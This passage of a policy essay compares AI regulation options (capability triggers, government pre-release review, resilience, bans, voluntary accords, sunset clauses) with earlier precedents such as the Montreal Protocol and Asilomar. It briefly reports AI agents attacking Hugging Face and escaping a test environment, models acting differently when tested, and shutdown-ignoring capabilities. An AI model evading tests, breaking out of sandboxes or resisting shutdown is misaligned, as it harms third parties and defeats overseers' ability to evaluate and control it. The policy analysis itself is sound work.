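Scientists could measure the gases and the ozone. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, dropped its opposition to international limits while it was developing substitutes to sell. Richer countries later paid into a fund for poorer ones. Governments soon turned the Montreal Protocol's cut in CFCs into a phase-out, and by 2022 they had eliminated almost 99% of the controlled substances. Scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066. The protocol is the most successful of these precedents, but instruments had already detected the damage when governments signed it, even though nobody could count the victims.

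The search for asteroids started with less evidence of immediate danger. In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which are large enough to threaten civilisation. It met that target about three years late, and none of those found is expected to hit the Earth in the next century. Taxpayers paid for the search, and no industry lost sales. NASA missed a second target, to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and fewer than half had been found by then. In 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit.

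Biologists had no such data in 1974, when some of them called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA). They feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with containment measures matched to each experiment's suspected danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. The rules delayed research and made laboratories more expensive, but researchers could test the fear on a small scale. They put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria rarely or never infected mice. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. No epidemic followed, though the tests suggest there might not have been one without the rules either.

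Nuclear regulators tried to limit the risk of accidents that had hardly ever happened. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death. A supporting target limited serious damage to a reactor's core to once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers estimate how often such damage would occur by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which fail often enough to measure.

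The calculations have been useful for finding weak points but less reliable as forecasts. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and five large ones had melted down, a rate of one per 2,900 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because four of the five were outside the United States and the designs varied. Still, three of the meltdowns happened at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the backup power of several reactors. Engineers who treat failures as independent will underestimate the likelihood of such events.

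### What AI has in common with them

The AI industry is most like the CFC industry in that only a few companies make the leading products, so a regulator would know whom to inspect. But a chemical company could sell its customers another refrigerant, while a developer told not to build a more capable model has no equally good substitute to offer.

Tests of AI capabilities are somewhat like tests of reactor pumps, except that with AI nobody has a reliable model of how a failure would lead to a catastrophe. AI models can also recognise some tests and may behave differently during them.

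The biologists' experience is somewhat encouraging because experts proposed restraint before anyone was hurt and relaxed it as they learned more. But the NIH could withhold money from most of the scientists involved, whereas private investors fund the leading AI companies. None of the four precedents helps much with entrenchment, because there is no equivalent of animal testing for a permanent dictatorship, and the government that would fund the precaution may also be the source of the danger.

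### Duties triggered by measured capabilities

A capability trigger lets a developer proceed freely until its model passes a specified test, after which the developer must add safeguards. Supporters like such triggers because they don't restrict weaker models and can take effect before anyone is hurt. The large developers already set triggers in their own safety frameworks, but these differ between companies.

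*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds at which AI companies require safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI's threshold depended on what a model could do, Google DeepMind's depended on how much extra harm it might cause, and Anthropic had none. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and the company's framework required new safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten, but no company cyber threshold applied to it.

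In July, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum, tested on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. A model reaches the lowest threshold if it sometimes completes all 32 steps with fixed software and a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The budget has to be fixed because models got up to 59% further when it rose from 10 million to 100 million. No model released before 2026 had finished the attack. Higher thresholds would cover models that independently find unknown software flaws or break into well-defended targets.

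The rule applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. Two successes in ten attempts, for example, give an interval of about 3% to 56%. This requirement is meant to stop one lucky result from triggering the rule, but it adds no protection because the method Anterola and colleagues chose puts the lower end above zero after a single success. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. They would fix that number in advance, which would at least treat companies equally, but a minimum success rate would guard better against lucky results.

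They also estimate the harm that such a model could add. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $225 million, an increase of $125 million.

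Anterola and colleagues estimate that, across ten types of attack, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to a global baseline of $500 billion. They compare this with the $1 billion property-damage figure in SB 53. To stay below that figure, a developer would have to limit attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access. The baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the results scale with it.

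| Annual cost of cybercrime without AI | Harm added by public access | Access that would keep added harm to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $136 billion | 0.7% |

The estimated harm from public access exceeds the limit in every row, but most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. The estimate also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. If defenders cancelled out all the added low-skill crime, such as phishing, about $18 billion in harm would remain. The comparison with SB 53 is loose because the law covers damage from a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small ones, so it is little help in judging the damage from a long blackout. Anterola and colleagues justify the trigger by the change from models that never completed the attack to models that sometimes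 do, not by the dollar figures.

A capability trigger works well when harm is long delayed, since it applies before the first victim. It works less well when severity is uncertain, because a test score doesn't measure how much harm will follow. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons. They describe the cyber threshold as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", since no regulator can compel the necessary audits across companies or punish a company that misses a shared minimum.

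A company loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so it has to test the model before then. But no company has a test for the slow entrenchment of a regime.

### Approval before release

Drug makers have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell a new medicine. A similar rule for AI would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that a product is safe enough before selling it. Normally a product can stay on the market until somebody shows that it is dangerous. Opponents at AEI fear that licensing would protect established developers from newcomers, and would instead let standards emerge from companies' experience.

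The United States moved towards approval in 2026 without passing a law. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a classified test of cyber capabilities would determine which models the framework covered. The NSA director would make the decisions. The order gave no criteria for choosing trusted partners, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq.

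The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed it unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that officials had approved a broad launch.

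The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only" because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor. The Center leans left, but the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also called the result licensing in disguise. Cato objected that officials had justified the export controls verbally, with no report of an expert-led evaluation.

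The framework remained secret, and on 9 September a coalition asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether companies could also share them with foreign governments.

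Approval suits irreversible releases because few other measures can stop a company from publishing weights it could never recall. The GPT-5.6 case also suggests that a review can be quick. But officials still can't be sure how severe the harm would be, and they can only assess the dangers their tests detect. Approval also doesn't cover what happens before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own test environment, so a rule about releases would not have prevented the attack.

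Secret approval makes it easier for a governing party to entrench itself. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that lets its own party use a new model before an election but denies it to opponents. It would let the government restrict models temporarily if Congress also required disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional power to override the decision. Those conditions would reduce the danger, as would a published standard. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the government's new test as the foundation that a workable mandatory system would need. But the test is classified, so a rejected company could hardly challenge the result in public.

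### Building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions based on extinction forecasts and propose an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, banks and utilities adopt new technology slowly. They want governments to use that time to make society better at absorbing shocks. They favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, competition among developers and better tools for defenders. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies because they think this would be hard to enforce and likely to create single points of failure.

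They also argue that many defences work better outside the model. A request for a persuasive email could come from a salesperson or a fraudster, and a chatbot has no way to distinguish them. An email service can check the sender's address and the links.

People can build resilience to a disaster without knowing how likely it is. In the hypothetical blackout costed earlier, spare equipment and trained crews would save $60 billion if they shortened the outage from two weeks to four days, whether an AI agent, a gang or a storm caused it. They might also stop a repairable disaster from becoming permanent.

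The approach is weaker when damage spreads faster than defenders can adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption mostly concerns legitimate organisations, which must follow safety rules and budgets. Criminals don't need anyone's approval, as the rapid spread of ARTEX showed. Resilience also can't help people recover from extinction. Independent courts and a free press make a society resilient against entrenchment, but only if they are strong before a regime tries to remove them.

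### Starting with present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The AI researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter distracted from harms that companies were already causing, including worker exploitation, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to be transparent about their training data and systems and accountable for what their products did.

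Regulators can measure many of the harms AI already causes, correct a rule that fails and show voters the results. If Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is right, and smaller harms can build up to an existential catastrophe, then reducing these harms also reduces existential risk. For example, the limits on police facial recognition in the EU's AI Act could protect people today and make it harder for a future government to entrench itself.

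A regulator who deals only with present harms will still miss dangers that do not develop from those harms. Rules on biased hiring software would not have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to escape their test. The four researchers objected to speculation about powerful future systems when the evidence was much weaker than it was by late 2026. Their concern about concentrated power has held up better, and it would apply to a secret licensing system as much as to the companies.

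### A ban or a pause

Supporters of a ban think no test or safeguard yet justifies the risk of building superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar proposed on 23 September 2026, would outlaw it and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running with clear rules and review processes. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands. A company that broke the ban could be dissolved, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", and a person could be imprisoned for up to 20 years. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the ban would be permanent.

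The bill would not require anyone to estimate how bad a catastrophe might be, and it would apply before anyone took an irreversible step. Its main difficulties are its definition and its cost. The bill's first definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale in 2026 meet this definition. A narrower definition, like any threshold, might leave out a dangerous system.

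The second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. It would cover an AI system that seizes power, but it fits less well with a president who uses AI to keep power, since that president would be entrenching the government rather than trying to overthrow it. A future president could also misuse the new agency's powers.

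A national ban would not bind other countries, so Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek an international prohibition, supported by export controls. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement with a similar aim, an international agreement to slow AI. Inspectors might detect a large data centre more easily than a hidden CFC factory. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a limit on computing power that worked one year might miss dangerous systems a few years later.

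### The White House accord and Britain's compact

President Trump chose voluntary commitments, in an accord he signed with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them too, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

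The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The standards are internal, so each of the six companies could meet the deadline in a different way. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House said only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

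The accord is closer to Asilomar than to the Montreal Protocol, because the people building the technology are setting their own limits. The NIH later made its grants conditional on following the biologists' rules. The accord gives the White House no equivalent penalty, though the companies know that the White House used export controls in June. State law might help more, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If a company wrote outside audits into its framework, California could enforce that commitment, at least until the company changed the framework.

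On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

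General principles can be a useful first step. In 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer without committing to any cuts, and two years later they added numerical limits at Montreal. But by then they had a chemical they could measure and had observed ozone loss. The compact would need something similarly specific, such as a shared capability test, before countries could check each other's compliance. Human oversight also does little to prevent entrenchment when the people in control belong to the regime.

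### Rules with an end date

Governments that act on weak evidence will sometimes be wrong, but they can limit the damage by deciding in advance when to review their rules. A review date requires officials to reconsider a rule, while a sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless legislators renew it.

Suppose legislators pass a rule that costs $1 billion a year and has an even chance of achieving nothing. If they leave it in place for 30 years, the expected waste is $15 billion. If the rule expires after five years unless they renew it, the expected waste falls to $2.5 billion, provided they recognise a useless rule and let it lapse. Reviews can also strengthen a rule. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments reassess their controls at least every four years, and they used early reviews to replace cuts in CFCs with a phase-out.

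Both methods depend on learning something before the deadline, which is difficult with rare catastrophes. If the annual risk is 1%, the chance of five years without a disaster is 95%. If the risk is 0.1%, the chance is 99.5%. Five quiet years therefore hardly help to distinguish the two risks, though a legislature might easily treat them as proof of safety. A useful review would cover near misses, test results and whether companies had complied.

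A law can also expire by accident. The 2015 US law on sharing information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, during a government shutdown, although it had broad support. Congress could restore that law with little lasting damage. If a ban on publishing a dangerous model's weights lapsed for as long, a developer could publish them, and restoring the ban would not get them back.

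The value of waiting depends on whether a decision can be undone. Suppose that holding back a model for a year costs its users $2 billion, and that there is a 10% chance the extra testing will reveal a flaw. If the company plans to publish the weights and the flaw would then cause $100 billion of harm, the expected loss from releasing now is $10 billion, so waiting is worthwhile. If the company plans to run the model on its own servers and could withdraw it after $5 billion of harm, the expected loss is only $500 million, so it is better to release the model and watch it closely. The calculation should also include irreversible harm from waiting, since patients may die before a delayed model helps to find a treatment.

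Surveillance powers, unlike restrictions on dangerous releases, should expire by default. If a parliament must vote to renew them, a future government has to defend them in public. This protection is imperfect even in a democracy. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Under an entrenched regime, the protection would be worthless because the regime would control the vote.
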